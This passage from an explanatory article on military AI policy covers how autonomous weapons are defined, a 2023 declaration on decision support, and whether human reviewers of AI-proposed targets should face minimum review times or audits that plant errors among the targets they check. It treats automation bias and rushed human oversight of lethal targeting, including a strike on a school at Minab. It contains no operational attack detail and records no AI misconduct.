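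The group's draft text describes an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention. An agreement using that description could restrict a drone like the Molniya, but it would not cover a headquarters where a person accepts a proposal every 45 seconds. Some delegations also want to discuss decision-support systems. Adding them would bring in mapping, intelligence and planning software that every modern army uses, and would probably make consensus even harder.

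A separate declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed, does cover decision support. It calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. The declaration addresses human review more directly than anything in the weapon talks, but it isn't binding and sets no standard for the training.

### Tighter rules and the case against them

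Advocates of tighter rules first argue that "appropriate" is too weak a word. If it can cover both an hour's study and a single click, a commander short of time will tend to choose the click. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong limits in the 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. A law would at least be harder to change than a directive, which the secretary can rewrite, or a doctrine that the public never sees.

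The main military argument against these rules is speed. The new doctrine states that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and speed up operations. A launcher that survives because a reviewer had to wait two minutes may kill soldiers or civilians. The White House also says that rivals use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, so an army that binds itself could lose to one that doesn't. Commanders also need flexibility, because no single review time would suit both an incoming missile and an ammunition depot.

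This argument is strong for missile defence, which the directive already exempts from senior review, and fairly strong for mobile launchers. It is weak for buildings that staff put on a target list before a war begins. A rule requiring at least two minutes of review for each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day against Iran would have meant about 33 hours of work, or less than three and a half hours for ten people.

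Two minutes with the same database entry would probably not have saved the school at Minab, because the reviewers needed different evidence. The military already had procedures that could have supplied it, target vetting and a check by the civilian-harm team, but both were optional. Making them mandatory for fixed sites would have required a slower and more independent review without delaying any response to a mobile launcher or an incoming missile. Neither the 2023 directive nor the Senate draft, as Liang describes it, includes such a rule.

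A rule setting a minimum review time would be harder to write for targets that appear at short notice. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but reviewers can satisfy it by waiting until the "accept" button becomes available. Congress could instead require commands to plant errors among the items reviewers check and report how many the reviewers reject. Commanders could then choose the pace of review, but they would have to show that reviewers still caught mistakes at that pace.
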